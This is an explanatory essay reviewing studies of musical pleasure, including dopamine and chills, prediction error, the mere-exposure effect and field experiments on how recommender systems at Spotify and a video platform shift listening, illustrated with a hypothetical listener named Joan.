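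Much of the brain research on musical pleasure uses music that gives people chills, because chills are intense and happen at a definite moment. *Intensely pleasurable responses to music correlate with activity in brain regions* (Blood and Zatorre, 2001) measured blood flow in the brain with positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive tracer. According to Grey Matters Journal's *the pleasure of music*, the listeners were musicians who each chose a classical piece that reliably gave them chills. They heard 90 seconds of their own piece and, for comparison, 90 seconds of another participant's.

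As the chills became more intense, blood flow changed in several regions that also respond to food, sex and addictive drugs, including the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that is central to reward. The listeners' brains responded in similar ways to different music. Since one person's favorite served as another person's comparison, the sound alone can't explain why responses to favorite and comparison music differed.

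Measuring blood flow doesn't show which chemicals are involved. Salimpoor's doctoral thesis, *Music, Emotion, and the Reward System* (2012), describes a 2011 experiment on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and learning. From 217 people who answered advertisements, the researchers chose ten who reliably had chills at the same points in their favorite music, and got usable PET data from eight. Each person heard favorites in one session and music they felt neutral about in another. The PET tracer competes with dopamine for the same receptors, so when less tracer binds, more dopamine is probably present. Less tracer bound in both the upper and lower striatum when people heard their favorites.

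The PET scan took an hour, so it could not show when the dopamine was released. The researchers then played music to the same people in a functional MRI scanner, which measures blood oxygen every two or three seconds. During the 15 seconds before a chill, activity rose most in the caudate, in the upper striatum. When the chill came, activity fell there and peaked in the nucleus accumbens, in the lower striatum. Salimpoor suggests that the two phases may correspond to wanting and liking.

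If so, some of Joan's pleasure in the strings may begin with the quiet passage that leads her to expect them, which is another reason not to cut the build-up.

The timing is less certain than the dopamine result, because the MRI scanner measured blood oxygen, and the researchers inferred the timing of dopamine release from it. Eight people selected for strong chills are also not representative of listeners in general. But *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies during naturalistic listening* (Gold et al., 2023) cites an analysis of 38 brain-imaging studies that also linked musical pleasure to the ventral striatum.

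### Paying for a song they had never heard

*Interactions Between the Nucleus Accumbens and Auditory Cortices Predict Music Reward Value* (Salimpoor, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2013) used songs that participants had never heard, because favorite songs bring back memories and listeners know what comes next in them. The researchers chose the songs with the help of recommendation services such as Pandora and Last.fm. Nineteen people heard 60 clips of 30 seconds each in the scanner and bid $0, $0.99, $1.29 or $2 for each song. They could keep whatever they didn't spend, so a high bid showed more reliably than a high rating that they wanted to hear the song again.

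Activity in the right nucleus accumbens accounted for 33 percent of the variation in bids among the 11 people who made enough bids at every price. The caudate accounted for another 10 percent. These figures are probably too high because, according to the thesis, the researchers first located the spots most active for songs people bid on, then used the same data to test how well those spots predicted the bids.

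The auditory cortex, which processes sound, was about equally active whatever people bid, but its activity rose and fell more closely with that of the accumbens when they heard songs they wanted. Salimpoor and colleagues propose that the auditory cortex stores patterns from a lifetime of listening, and that people use them to predict how a new song will go. If they are right, Joan's pleasure in a song composed a minute ago still depends on thousands of older ones. The scans are consistent with this proposal, but the experiment didn't measure what people had heard before or what they expected.

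The researchers also invited people for scanning based on how well the recommendations had predicted their purchases in an earlier session. The results may therefore provide little evidence about people whose tastes are hard to predict.

### Changing the pleasure while keeping the music

Brain scans can't show whether activity in the reward system causes pleasure or merely accompanies it. *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues, 2019) tested this with drugs. Over three sessions, 27 people each took levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors; and a placebo, one per session. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which one was given in each session. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both their pleasure and their motivation to hear the music, and risperidone reduced both.

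The effect on pleasure was unexpected because animal research has tied dopamine mainly to motivation and learning, and the pleasure of things like food mainly to opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, as ICREA, a Catalan research institution, notes in its summary of the study. Dopamine may contribute to pleasure more directly when the reward is abstract. It may also make people more eager for the next musical phrase, which may lead them to enjoy it more. The increase in pleasure with levodopa is more convincing than the effect of risperidone, which also acts on other chemical systems and can make people drowsy.

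Bodily arousal and pleasure usually rise together during ordinary listening, and Salimpoor found that they did so even when people had no chills. But an opioid drug can separate the two. In an experiment that Kondoh and colleagues describe, the drug raised skin conductance, a measure of arousal, but not reported chills.

*Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* (2025) combined PET with functional MRI and found that music people enjoyed engaged the brain's opioid system, while their hearts beat faster and their pupils responded more strongly. The opioid system may therefore be involved in musical pleasure even if a drug that stimulates it further doesn't make music more enjoyable.

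Mas-Herrero, Dagher and Zatorre (2017), in *Modulating musical reward sensitivity up and down with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, changed people's enjoyment of music without a drug. They sent magnetic pulses through the skull to a region at the left front of the brain that influences dopamine release in the striatum. In one session the pulses were in a pattern that excites this region, in another they were in a pattern that inhibits it, and in a third the researchers turned the coil so that it had no real effect. Afterward, participants listened to five of their own favorite songs and ten recent songs that had reached the Canadian top 40 but not the top five. They held down buttons to show how much pleasure they felt, and bid their own money on the chart songs. The researchers treated the button presses as a measure of liking and the bids as a measure of wanting.

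Hayward reports in *Brain stimulation can change how much we enjoy and value music* that excitatory brain stimulation raised people's enjoyment of music, their bodily arousal and the amount they would pay for it, while inhibitory stimulation lowered all three. The music can't explain the difference, because people heard the same favorites in every session and the researchers matched the chart songs across sessions.

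A follow-up with 17 people, *Unraveling the Temporal Dynamics of Reward Signals in Music-Induced Pleasure with TMS* (Mas-Herrero, Dagher and colleagues, 2021), added brain scans and found that the changes in pleasure went along with changes in the accumbens and in its connections with frontal and auditory areas. Mas-Herrero and colleagues conclude that the accumbens is indispensable to musical reward. That goes a little too far, since enjoyment could fall with accumbens activity without disappearing when there is none. Results also depend on the method. *Exploring the Effects of Brain Stimulation on Musical Taste* reports no effect from applying a weak electric current to the same region.

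These experiments show that the same song can give the same listener more or less pleasure, but they don't show a change of taste. If stimulation made Joan enjoy both strings and jazz 10 percent more, she would still prefer whichever she preferred before.

### Two kinds of prediction error

Joan's expectations can also change her pleasure, and a music service affects those every time it plays a song. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward the person expected:

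δ = r − V

If Joan expects a song to give her 5 and it gives her 8, δ is 3. In the standard model of learning, she then raises her expectation by some fraction of the error:

new V = V + αδ

With α at 0.5, she expects 6.5 from the song next time. If it gives her 8 again, the error is 1.5, and the time after that it is 0.75. The song is as good as before, but it exceeds her expectations by less each time. Her pleasure would soon disappear if it depended entirely on δ.

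Gold and colleagues (2019), in *Musical reward prediction errors engage the nucleus accumbens and motivate learning*, tested whether music produces reward prediction errors. Twenty people made choices that led, with different probabilities, to music with a pleasant, consonant ending or an unpleasant, dissonant one. They gradually learned which choices gave better odds of a pleasant ending. The people whose nucleus accumbens activity most closely followed a model's prediction errors learned the most, according to McGill University, where the researchers worked.

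McGill calls this the first evidence that such errors cause musical pleasure. The researchers controlled the endings but only observed the brain activity, so the study is stronger evidence for the more modest claim that people will learn to make choices that bring them music they like, much as they would for money. Participants learned where to find pleasant endings, but the task did not require their taste for those endings to change.

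A listener can also mispredict the music itself. Hansen, Dietz and Vuust (2017), in *Predictions and the brain*, distinguish predicting the next chord from predicting how much the listener will like it, and complain that researchers sometimes confuse the two. If a pianist hits a wrong note, the listener is very surprised by the sound, but her reward prediction error is negative because she likes it less than she expected to.

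### Uncertainty and surprise

*Uncertainty and surprise jointly predict musical pleasure* (Cheung, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) studied expectations about the music itself. It used a computer model that had learned which chords tend to follow which in pop songs. For each chord, the model estimated how uncertain a listener would be before hearing it and how surprising it would be.

The usual measures come from information theory. If a chord has probability p, its surprise is

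surprise = −log₂ p

and the uncertainty before it is the average surprise over all the chords that might come:

uncertainty = −Σ p log₂ p

Both are measured in bits. Suppose that after one passage, the next chord has a 90 percent chance of being the home chord, where the music comes to rest, and a 10 percent chance of being one other chord. After a second, more ambiguous passage, one chord has a 40 percent chance and six others have a 10 percent chance each. The last column shows which chord should give more pleasure after each passage if the pattern Cheung and colleagues found applies.

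| Passage | Uncertainty beforehand | Chord that arrives | Surprise | Expected pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.47 | The 90 percent chord | 0.15 | Lower |
| Clear | 0.47 | The 10 percent chord | 3.32 | Higher |
| Ambiguous | 2.52 | The 40 percent chord | 1.32 | Higher |
| Ambiguous | 2.52 | A 10 percent chord | 3.32 | Lower |

People got more pleasure from a surprising chord when they had been fairly sure what was coming, but preferred a chord that fitted their expectations when they had been unsure. The two 10 percent chords in the table are equally surprising, yet only one of them should please. A generator that only added surprises would therefore do worse than one that kept track of what Joan expected.

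Researchers are less sure where in the brain this happens. Cheung and colleagues found the joint effect of uncertainty and surprise in the amygdala, hippocampus and auditory cortex, while the nucleus accumbens responded only to uncertainty. *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness*, which used three real pieces of music, found that surprises did activate the accumbens, more strongly in people who found the music more pleasant. Surprises in whole pieces can come from rhythm, loudness or a new instrument as well as from chords, which may explain the difference. This disagreement about location doesn't undermine what listeners reported about their pleasure.

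This pattern may be one explanation for the gamelan example. When Joan first hears the music, she has no idea what will come next and nearly everything surprises her, which is the unpleasant combination in the last row. After a few hearings, she has learned enough that some phrases meet her expectations and others surprise her pleasantly. After many more, she is certain what will come and is always right, as in the first row. Her enjoyment would rise and then fall, as Knight assumes. However, Cheung and colleagues studied chords in a familiar style and didn't follow anyone learning a new one.

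### People who get little from music

Some people enjoy food or winning money as much as anyone else but feel little when they hear music. Researchers call this specific musical anhedonia and have linked it to weaker communication between the auditory cortex and the ventral striatum. Conversely, Kondoh and colleagues cite evidence that people who often get chills from music have stronger physical connections between auditory areas and regions involved in emotion. A music generator might be unable to give a person with musical anhedonia much pleasure, however well it predicted her reactions.

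*Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* (Bignardi et al., 2025) suggests that differences in how much people enjoy music are partly genetic. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins resemble each other more, genes are a likely reason. Using data from more than 9,000 Swedish twins, the researchers estimated that genetic differences account for 54 percent of the variation in how much reward people get from music. Many of these genetic influences were separate from those that affect music perception and general sensitivity to reward.

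The study measured how rewarding people find music, so it doesn't support the idea of a fixed target. Two twins could score the same while one loved opera and the other techno. A heritable trait can also change, because heritability describes the sources of variation in a population under existing conditions, which didn't include software that composed for each twin. Kondoh and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who had not enjoyed music at first came to enjoy it more when a system adjusted the sound to strengthen brain signals associated with pleasure. If that result is reliable, even a listener's general capacity to enjoy music may be able to increase somewhat.

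### How quickly the target moves

Suppose Joan has heard the clear passage 100 times, and it led to the home chord 90 times and the alternative 10 times. She estimates each chord's chance from these counts. The software detects that she loves the alternative and uses it in the next 80 songs. The count is now 90 to 90, so the alternative has a 50 percent chance, and its surprise, which was part of the reason she liked it, has fallen from 3.32 bits to 1.

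If she had heard the passage 10,000 times in the same proportions, 80 more songs with the alternative chord would raise the probability she assigns to it only from 10 percent to 10.7 percent. The chord would surprise her almost as much as before, so the software could treat her taste as fixed for a long time. How fast her expectations change also depends on whether she gives recent songs more weight than old ones, and on whether she comes to expect the chord more often from this software but not from other music.

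Even a system designed only to serve Joan will inevitably change what she expects, though the change may be tiny. A radio station or a shelf of records does this too, but the software can concentrate the change by repeating whichever feature is currently working and leaving everything else out. Learned expectations may also be part of what Stigler and Becker call music capital. In their terms, the software helps build Joan's capital with every song, and that capital can be of a kind that is useful for only one style.

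Surprise can't fully explain musical pleasure, because people often love songs they know by heart. For the 2011 experiment, the researchers chose listeners whose chills did not fade with repetition. Salimpoor discusses two kinds of expectation that may help explain why the pleasure lasts. Joan can know that the unusual chord is coming in this song and still hear it as unusual, because in most other songs the home chord would have come. But some participants had grown bored with Pachelbel's Canon or Clair de Lune and chose it as their neutral music. The researchers also asked participants to stop listening to their favorites during the study so that their responses would be as strong as possible.

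Most of these experiments tested people in one to three sessions, and the drug and stimulation experiments compared temporary states. None followed people's preferences for months. Patterns people learn during an hour in a scanner may be gone the next day, so studies of repeated listening are a better test of how liking changes. Even lasting knowledge of a style is different from liking it. A supermarket employee could learn to predict the store's background music perfectly and still always choose to listen to something else.

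## How repeated exposure changes what people like

Suppose Joan's software plays gamelan music for her every morning for a year, whatever she does. If hearing something often enough always made people like it, a company could give Joan a taste for any music it chose just by playing it to her. In the 1960s, the psychologist Robert Zajonc made the similar claim that repeated contact with a stimulus is enough to improve a person's attitude toward it, even if nothing pleasant comes with it. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect.

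### Made-up words and yearbook photographs

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) showed 72 students made-up "Turkish" words up to 25 times each. The students said each word aloud, then guessed how good its meaning was on a scale from 0 to 6. The words shown most often varied between students, so the sound of a word couldn't explain the result. Words the students had never seen averaged 2.56, and words they had seen 25 times averaged 3.61.

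The effect also appeared with invented Chinese-like characters, which students saw for only two seconds at a time. It was a little less consistent when students rated how much they might like men in yearbook photographs. The Psychologist describes another study of faces that found no effect, perhaps because people are reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on their face.

In Zajonc's account, attitudes improve with the logarithm of the number of exposures. If n is that number, a simple version is

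rating = a + b ln(n + 1)

For the Turkish words, a is 2.56 and b is about 0.32. The first 25 exposures raised the rating by 1.05 points, but on this curve another 1.05 points would take 650 more exposures. The software could therefore change Joan's feelings about gamelan much faster than her feelings about strings, which she has heard all her life. Zajonc used the same reasoning to explain why other researchers found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words.

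His explanation was that new things make people uneasy and the unease fades if nothing bad happens. He also cited experiments in which one group rated how much they liked words, characters and faces, while another group chose which ones to explore. The more the second group explored an item, the less the first group tended to like it, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69. Software that treated Joan's curiosity as a sign of liking could therefore badly misjudge what she likes.

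Most of Zajonc's stimuli started out close to neutral, so they don't show whether exposure can overcome dislike. *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning* (Zajonc, Markus and Wilson, 1974) found that people came to feel better even about stimuli that started out negative, unless something negative accompanied every exposure. That exception could matter for music, because if Joan finds gamelan unpleasant, each hearing may itself be a bad experience.

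### The size and shape of the effect

*Exposure and Affect* (Bornstein, 1989) combined two decades of experiments and found an average correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and liking. This is a modest effect, corresponding to about 7 percent of the variation in liking. It was stronger when people saw several complex stimuli briefly and rated them after a delay. It was weaker when they saw one simple stimulus repeatedly, and liking often stopped rising after about ten exposures.

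Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, looked at the shape of the curve, using 268 estimates from 81 articles. They found that liking rises at first but that the rise slows and eventually reverses. The simplest curve of this kind is

liking = a + bn − cn²

where b and c are positive. Liking peaks after b/2c exposures and then falls.

Montoya and colleagues found that liking rises and then falls with repeated exposure to visual stimuli, but they did not find this pattern for sounds. Knight's model of music discovery assumes that enjoyment of a style rises and then falls, so this research supports it less than it would support a similar model of pictures. Montoya and colleagues also concluded that no existing theory adequately explains their findings.

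The best-known explanation of the inverted U comes from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. He thought people prefer things that are moderately stimulating. Unfamiliar or complicated things are too stimulating, and very familiar or simple ones aren't stimulating enough. As people get used to something, they feel safer with it, but they also get bored. Suppose these two processes change Joan's liking for a piece by

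6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) − 0.5n

after n hearings. The first part is the benefit of familiarity, which can never exceed 6, and the second is boredom, which keeps growing. Her liking goes up by 2.5 points with the first hearing and peaks at 3.75 points above the start after the third. By the twelfth, boredom has canceled the whole gain. If she got bored half as fast, perhaps because the piece was more complex or she was barely listening, that would take 24 hearings.

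### Repeated music

*Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, by Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, tested whether attention makes this difference. Forty students heard 15-second excerpts of orchestral music 2, 8 or 32 times in one session. Half listened closely because they had to name the lead instrument each time. The others heard the music quietly in one ear while they counted words in a Stephen King story playing in the other.

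The close listeners liked the excerpts most after eight hearings, and after 32 they liked them no more than excerpts they had never heard. The students who were following the story liked the music more with each increase in the number of hearings, up to 32. The researchers also tried mechanical sequences of five to nine piano notes. Close listeners' liking for these didn't change, even after 64 hearings. Inattentive listeners came to like them slightly more, although they could barely tell which ones they had heard.

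These results fit Berlyne's account fairly well. According to a rival theory, familiar things are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for liking unless they remember the earlier exposures and correct for them. This could explain the results for the piano notes, but the inattentive students' memory for the orchestral excerpts improved along with their liking, which the theory doesn't predict.

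*Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* (Madison and Schiölde, 2017) spread the repetition over about four weeks, which is closer to how people normally listen to music than hearing the same 15 seconds 32 times in well under an hour. Fifteen adults listened to 40 unfamiliar instrumental excerpts, which musicians had sorted into four levels of complexity. They heard each excerpt once a day, wherever they liked, and rated it on the 1st, 10th, 19th and 28th hearings.

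Liking rose at every level, with no sign of an inverted U. Four people's liking fell slightly in the later sessions, almost always for the simpler music, but none of these declines was statistically significant. Madison and Schiölde suggest that the declines in earlier studies came from unnatural conditions. But according to their diaries, the listeners mostly heard the music during chores, meals or drives, so the two studies' findings may be consistent. Both found that liking keeps growing when people hear music in the background, which is how Joan hears much of hers.

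The four-week study has weaknesses. The participants were one researcher's acquaintances, or their friends, who were willing to listen for 40 minutes a day. They heard every excerpt equally often, so nobody can tell whether they would also have given higher ratings by the end to music they had never heard. Older classroom studies had similar problems. In one that Zajonc reviewed, students heard jazz and classical records once a week for 25 weeks and came to like the classical records more, but not the jazz. He warned that teachers in such studies often announced their own preferences, and that students could hear each other's answers.

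### Good paintings and bad paintings

James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, argued that exposure helps explain why some paintings stay famous. Cutting (2003) chose 66 pairs of similar Impressionist pictures and counted how often each picture appeared in books in the university's library. Students tended to prefer the picture in each pair that appeared more often, although they recognized very few of the pictures. Young children's preferences didn't follow the book counts, which suggests that the more famous pictures weren't simply more attractive to everyone.

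He then tried to change the preference. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed another class a few paintings for two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, the class saw the less-published painting in each of 51 pairs four times and the more-published one once. At the end, students chose the more-published painting 48 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent in a class two years earlier that hadn't seen the slides.

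Cutting didn't assign students to the two classes at random, but the shift appeared in 41 of the 51 pairs. Seeing each painting for a total of eight seconds, spread over months, seems to have removed the better-known paintings' advantage. Cutting concluded that exposure alone could explain the results, without any judgment of quality. However, both paintings in each pair were by the same Impressionist, so large differences in quality were unlikely.

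In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) describe repeatedly showing people paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose glowing landscapes many critics despise. People came to like the Kinkade paintings less. Their liking for the Millais paintings didn't fall, and one of the researchers says in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* that it rose.

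Together, the two studies suggest that exposure can determine which of several good things people prefer but can't make them like something bad. Even this limited effect would be enough to steer Joan toward one of several styles she could enjoy equally.

The Kinkade result may have a cause other than the paintings' quality. The paintings may be simple or similar to each other, in which case Berlyne would expect people to get bored with them quickly. Because the experiment included only one disliked artist, it can't separate the effect of bad art from the effect of art that is easy to take in.

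It would also be hard to use this result to define bad art. Meskin and colleagues considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan as examples of bad art in a follow-up, but dropped the paintings when they started to like them. If researchers remove every "bad" painting that improves with exposure, the ones they keep will seem to get worse.

The limit could still apply to generated media. Software that searches for the strongest first reaction might make music that is like a Kinkade painting, pleasant at first but tiresome by the tenth hearing. If Joan hears each song only once, she won't find out whether she would tire of it, and the software will have no data on it.

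### Other people's choices

Most people hear music along with evidence of what others think of it, such as charts, play counts and friends' recommendations. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested the effect of this evidence in Music Lab, a 2006 online experiment with more than 14,000 participants. Participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others were in one of eight separate groups and also saw how often people in their own group had downloaded each song.

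When people could see the download counts, the gap between popular and unpopular songs widened. Different songs also succeeded in different groups. One song that ranked 26th among people who chose independently came first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere.

In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity chart, so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs the false ranking became accurate, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. As with the paintings, outside influence most affected songs of middling appeal.

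Downloads measure what people chose that day, and the experiments didn't test whether their tastes changed. Joan's case also differs because nobody else hears her songs, so there is no real chart to influence her. The software might imitate one by telling her that "people like you" love gamelan.

### When in life tastes form

The effect of a year of gamelan may also depend on Joan's age. In 1989 the marketing researchers Morris Holbrook and Robert Schindler played people excerpts from hits of 1932 to 1986. Listeners tended to prefer songs from when they were about 24. In a 2018 analysis of Spotify data, the economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz found a lower age. Favorite songs came out, on average, when women were 13 and men were 14.

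This could mean that people have a sensitive period for acquiring musical taste. But young people also tend to have more time for music and hear it with friends, and they may love the songs for the memories. Zajonc's logarithmic curve offers another explanation. If it applies to whole styles, hearing 50 more songs in a style would change the attitude of someone who has heard 50 about 70 times as much as that of someone who has heard 5,000. Early exposure would then matter more even without a sensitive period.

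Whichever of these explanations is right, we should be more concerned about a generator that a child uses every day than about one that Joan starts using at 40. But this evidence doesn't rule out adults acquiring new tastes, and the adults in Madison and Schiölde's study, who were 51 on average, came to like unfamiliar music more within a month.

### How listeners enter a new genre

Adults keep finding unfamiliar music when they can choose from a whole catalogue. In *Familiarizing with Music*, Moscati, Afchar and colleagues (2025) followed 4,070 users of the streaming service Deezer for a year. They grouped songs into 128 clusters, roughly equivalent to genres, based on which songs people put in the same playlists. A cluster counted as new if the user hadn't played anything from it for at least the first six months.

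People tended to enter a new cluster through songs that were more popular and less typical than the cluster's average song. Over the next several songs, they moved toward less popular, more typical music. This resembles the gradual introduction that worked best in Nonnemaker and colleagues' small experiment on unfamiliar genres. For example, a listener might get to know gamelan through a film score that borrows from it before trying a traditional recording.

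The pattern was weak, with correlations of −0.11 for popularity and −0.15 for distance from the typical song. The study also left out songs that a user played only once, so the data provide little information about songs people tried and rejected. Deezer's own playlists and recommendations may have put the popular songs first. The study measured listening, so it can't show whether people liked the typical songs any better by the time they reached them.

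### Repeating a style without repeating a song

Joan's generator may never play the same song twice, whereas nearly all of these experiments repeated particular items. They still provide some evidence about whether familiarity with a style makes people like new examples of it. Zajonc's students rated words they had never seen after seeing 86 cards with similar words. If the effect of familiarity had spread fully to all such words, the students should have rated the new ones about as highly as the old, but they rated them about a point lower. Szpunar and colleagues' close listeners heard 84 orchestral excerpts and still preferred the ones they had heard eight times to new ones.

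Much of the effect was therefore specific to the particular word or excerpt. People may also have come to like the style more, but the experiments can't show how much, because nobody rated the new items without first being exposed to similar ones. Szpunar and colleagues mention experiments in which liking did spread to new stimuli, but people in those experiments saw the stimuli too briefly to notice them, so the results are a poor guide to listening.

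In Madison and Schiölde's study, whether people already listened to similar music was the best predictor of how much they liked an excerpt, somewhat better than the number of times they had heard it. This could be because exposure to a style creates a taste for it, or because people listen to styles they like. Nonnemaker and colleagues came closer to testing directly whether exposure creates a taste. Their abrupt group heard many songs from an unfamiliar genre and grew to like the genre less.

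In a better test, one group would hear 30 different gamelan pieces once each, another would hear a single piece 30 times, and a third would hear none. A few weeks later, all three would rate a gamelan piece that none of them had heard. If the first group liked it more than the third, exposure to a style can create some taste for it. Comparing the first two groups would show whether variety or repetition works better.

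Boredom also seems partly specific to the item. Szpunar and colleagues' close listeners tired of the excerpts they had heard 32 times, but in the same session they liked the ones they had heard eight times. If they had simply been tired of orchestral music, they should have liked both less. A generator that never repeats itself would spare Joan this kind of boredom, but she would hear each song only once and miss the extra pleasure that close listeners got by the eighth hearing. To give her that, the software would have to replay songs, or at least reuse a melody she knew.

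## What recommender systems have done to people's preferences

Suppose Joan goes back to an ordinary music service. In January it offers her 50 string pieces and 50 jazz pieces, and she plays half of each. In June she plays 40 string pieces and 10 jazz pieces. Her listening history alone can't show whether her preferences changed, because it would be the same whatever mix the service offered her in June. If it offered 80 string pieces and 20 jazz pieces, she still played half of each, and her preferences may not have changed. If it offered 50 of each again, she played 80 percent of the string pieces and 20 percent of the jazz, and her preferences probably changed.

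The service might also have become better at predicting what Joan likes. If it identified the string pieces she had always preferred, she would play a larger share of the string pieces it offered, even if her taste hadn't changed. A researcher who knew both what the service offered and what Joan played could rule out a simple change in the offers, but might still mistake better predictions for a new taste. The causes also affect each other, because the service bases its offers on what she plays.

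### A sleep reminder that kept people watching

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how hard it is to separate these explanations, even with a company's own data. In 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips urging viewers to go to bed. For about a week, it ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 percent of its users. The boost ended once a user had received one clip, so it changed at most one video in a feed of about 400 a day.

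The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18 percent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the second. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75 percent more late at night and 2.18 percent more overall. Their overall use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks before the difference faded, but their late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher after eight weeks.

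Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities and similar entertainment. It rarely showed them such videos, so it had little data to correct the estimate. The reminders supplied that data, and the recommender then changed what it showed them. As evidence, the researchers found that games, anime and sports took up a larger share of the feed after the campaign, while news and music took up less. The categories that gained most tended to be those the recommender had already been showing to celebrity fans. Use of live streams, which a different system selects, didn't change.

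Because the platform chose the users at random, we can be confident that the campaign caused the extra viewing, but less confident about why. The feed takes the time of day into account, so people who watched more at 2 a.m. might have received a different mix of videos even if the recommender had learned nothing. They might also have kept watching late out of habit. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit should repeat people's old viewing patterns, not change the mix across 38 categories, but a habit of watching at a different hour could repeat those patterns and still change the mix.

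Users also played a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better choices within each category, though they can't fully rule out that people had become more willing to watch. The recommender increased celebrity videos most for people who had previously received a moderate number, as the researchers' explanation predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

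A more direct test would stop the recommender from learning from the reminders for half of the people who received them. If that half also kept watching late, the recommender's learning couldn't be the main cause.

In Luo and colleagues' account, people's tastes never changed, and the platform found an interest it had missed. Someone who saw only the viewing figures might have accused the platform of creating that interest. The researchers didn't ask whether people enjoyed the extra videos or regretted the lost sleep, so the experiment can show a better match only in terms of engagement.

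A generator could learn this way with every song. If Joan's software had wrongly inferred that she disliked loud brass, her reaction to a single trumpet in a string piece could correct the error. One exposure wouldn't be enough for the gamelan in the earlier example, because Joan has to hear it several times before she likes it.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many services show a predicted rating beside each item. In three laboratory experiments, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) tested whether such predictions change how much people say they like something. In the first two, participants saw a rating that supposedly came from a recommender, watched a television program, and rated it immediately afterward. Those who had seen a higher rating tended to give a higher one. The effect depended on how reliable they thought the recommender was, which suggests they weren't just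 copying the last number they saw. In the third experiment, the researchers moved the predictions up or down by different amounts, and people's ratings moved roughly in proportion.

These experiments measured stated preferences directly and controlled the cause, which the field studies mostly can't do. But a person may give a higher rating because she enjoyed the program more or because she doubts her own judgment, and researchers can't tell which from the rating alone. Each rating also covers only one program on one day, so someone who gives a comedy an extra half star because of a prediction may be no keener to watch comedies next month.

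Even a temporary effect can bias the recommender. Suppose Joan would give a song 6 out of 10, but the service predicts 9 and her rating moves 30 percent of the way toward the prediction. She gives it 6.9, so the service measures an error of 2.1 points when the actual error was 3. If it then trains on her rating, it will overestimate how much she likes similar songs. A generator that showed Joan the message "we made this because you'll love it" could have the same effect without showing a number.

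### What people listen to

The clearest experimental evidence on consumption comes from Spotify. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, they all saw a row of ten podcast suggestions near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a neural network picked the podcasts based mainly on the music each person listened to. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age, sex and country.

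Personalization increased podcast streams per person by 28.90 percent. The whole increase came from people who wouldn't otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly less.

To measure how varied each person's listening was, the researchers used entropy:

diversity = −Σ s ln s

where s is the share of a person's streams in each category. Someone who listens only to comedy scores 0, and someone who divides her time equally between comedy and news scores 0.69. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the average score was about 11.5 percent lower with personalization. The researchers estimate nearly the same drop for those who would have listened with either kind of suggestion, so the drop doesn't come only from the newcomers.

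Although each person heard a narrower range, people's listening became less alike. A measure of how much each person's mix of categories differed from the group's average rose by 5.96 percent.

A weakness of the diversity measure is that it relies on category labels that podcast makers choose, and some podcasts have several. Playing one show with four labels therefore counts as more diverse than playing two quite different shows both labeled "comedy". Holtz and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the drop in measured diversity came from personalization favoring shows with fewer labels.

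Personalization also affected listening that began elsewhere in the app, where people streamed about 10 percent more podcasts and the average person's listening was about 3 percent less diverse. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may be able to change preferences. But someone who finds a podcast on the home screen may open the next episode from her library even if her taste in podcasts hasn't changed.

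The researchers followed the same people for another two and a half months. The effects shrank quickly after the experiment, and some disappeared. This is evidence against a lasting preference shift, but it is weakened by Spotify varying how often it displayed podcasts during those months. The experiment also tested two weeks of suggestions on people who were new to podcasts, so it didn't measure what years of personalized music would do to a taste they already have.

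Other field experiments have had different results. Holtz and colleagues describe one by Claussen and colleagues in which personalization also narrowed what individuals consumed, even in parts of the website without personalized recommendations. In another, by Lee and Hosanagar, a recommender had no effect on the variety of each person's choices or increased it slightly, but it made people's choices more alike. For example, if four people would each have chosen a different item, A, B, C or D, and a recommender leads them all to choose both A and B, each person chooses two items instead of one, but the group as a whole chooses only two instead of four. The results may differ partly because researchers define variety differently, and two distinct products can be of the same kind.

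### Who chose the song

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) measured how varied people's listening was, using the histories of more than 100 million listeners over 28 days in July 2019. They represented each song as a vector (a list of numbers), so that songs often put in the same playlists had similar vectors. For each listener, they averaged the vectors of all the songs played, then calculated how similar the songs were, on average, to that average vector. A score of 1 means all the songs' vectors point in the same direction, and lower scores mean more varied listening.

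Almost everyone's listening was more varied when they chose the music themselves than when Spotify chose it. Over a year, people whose listening became more varied also shifted toward their own libraries and playlists and away from Spotify's selections.

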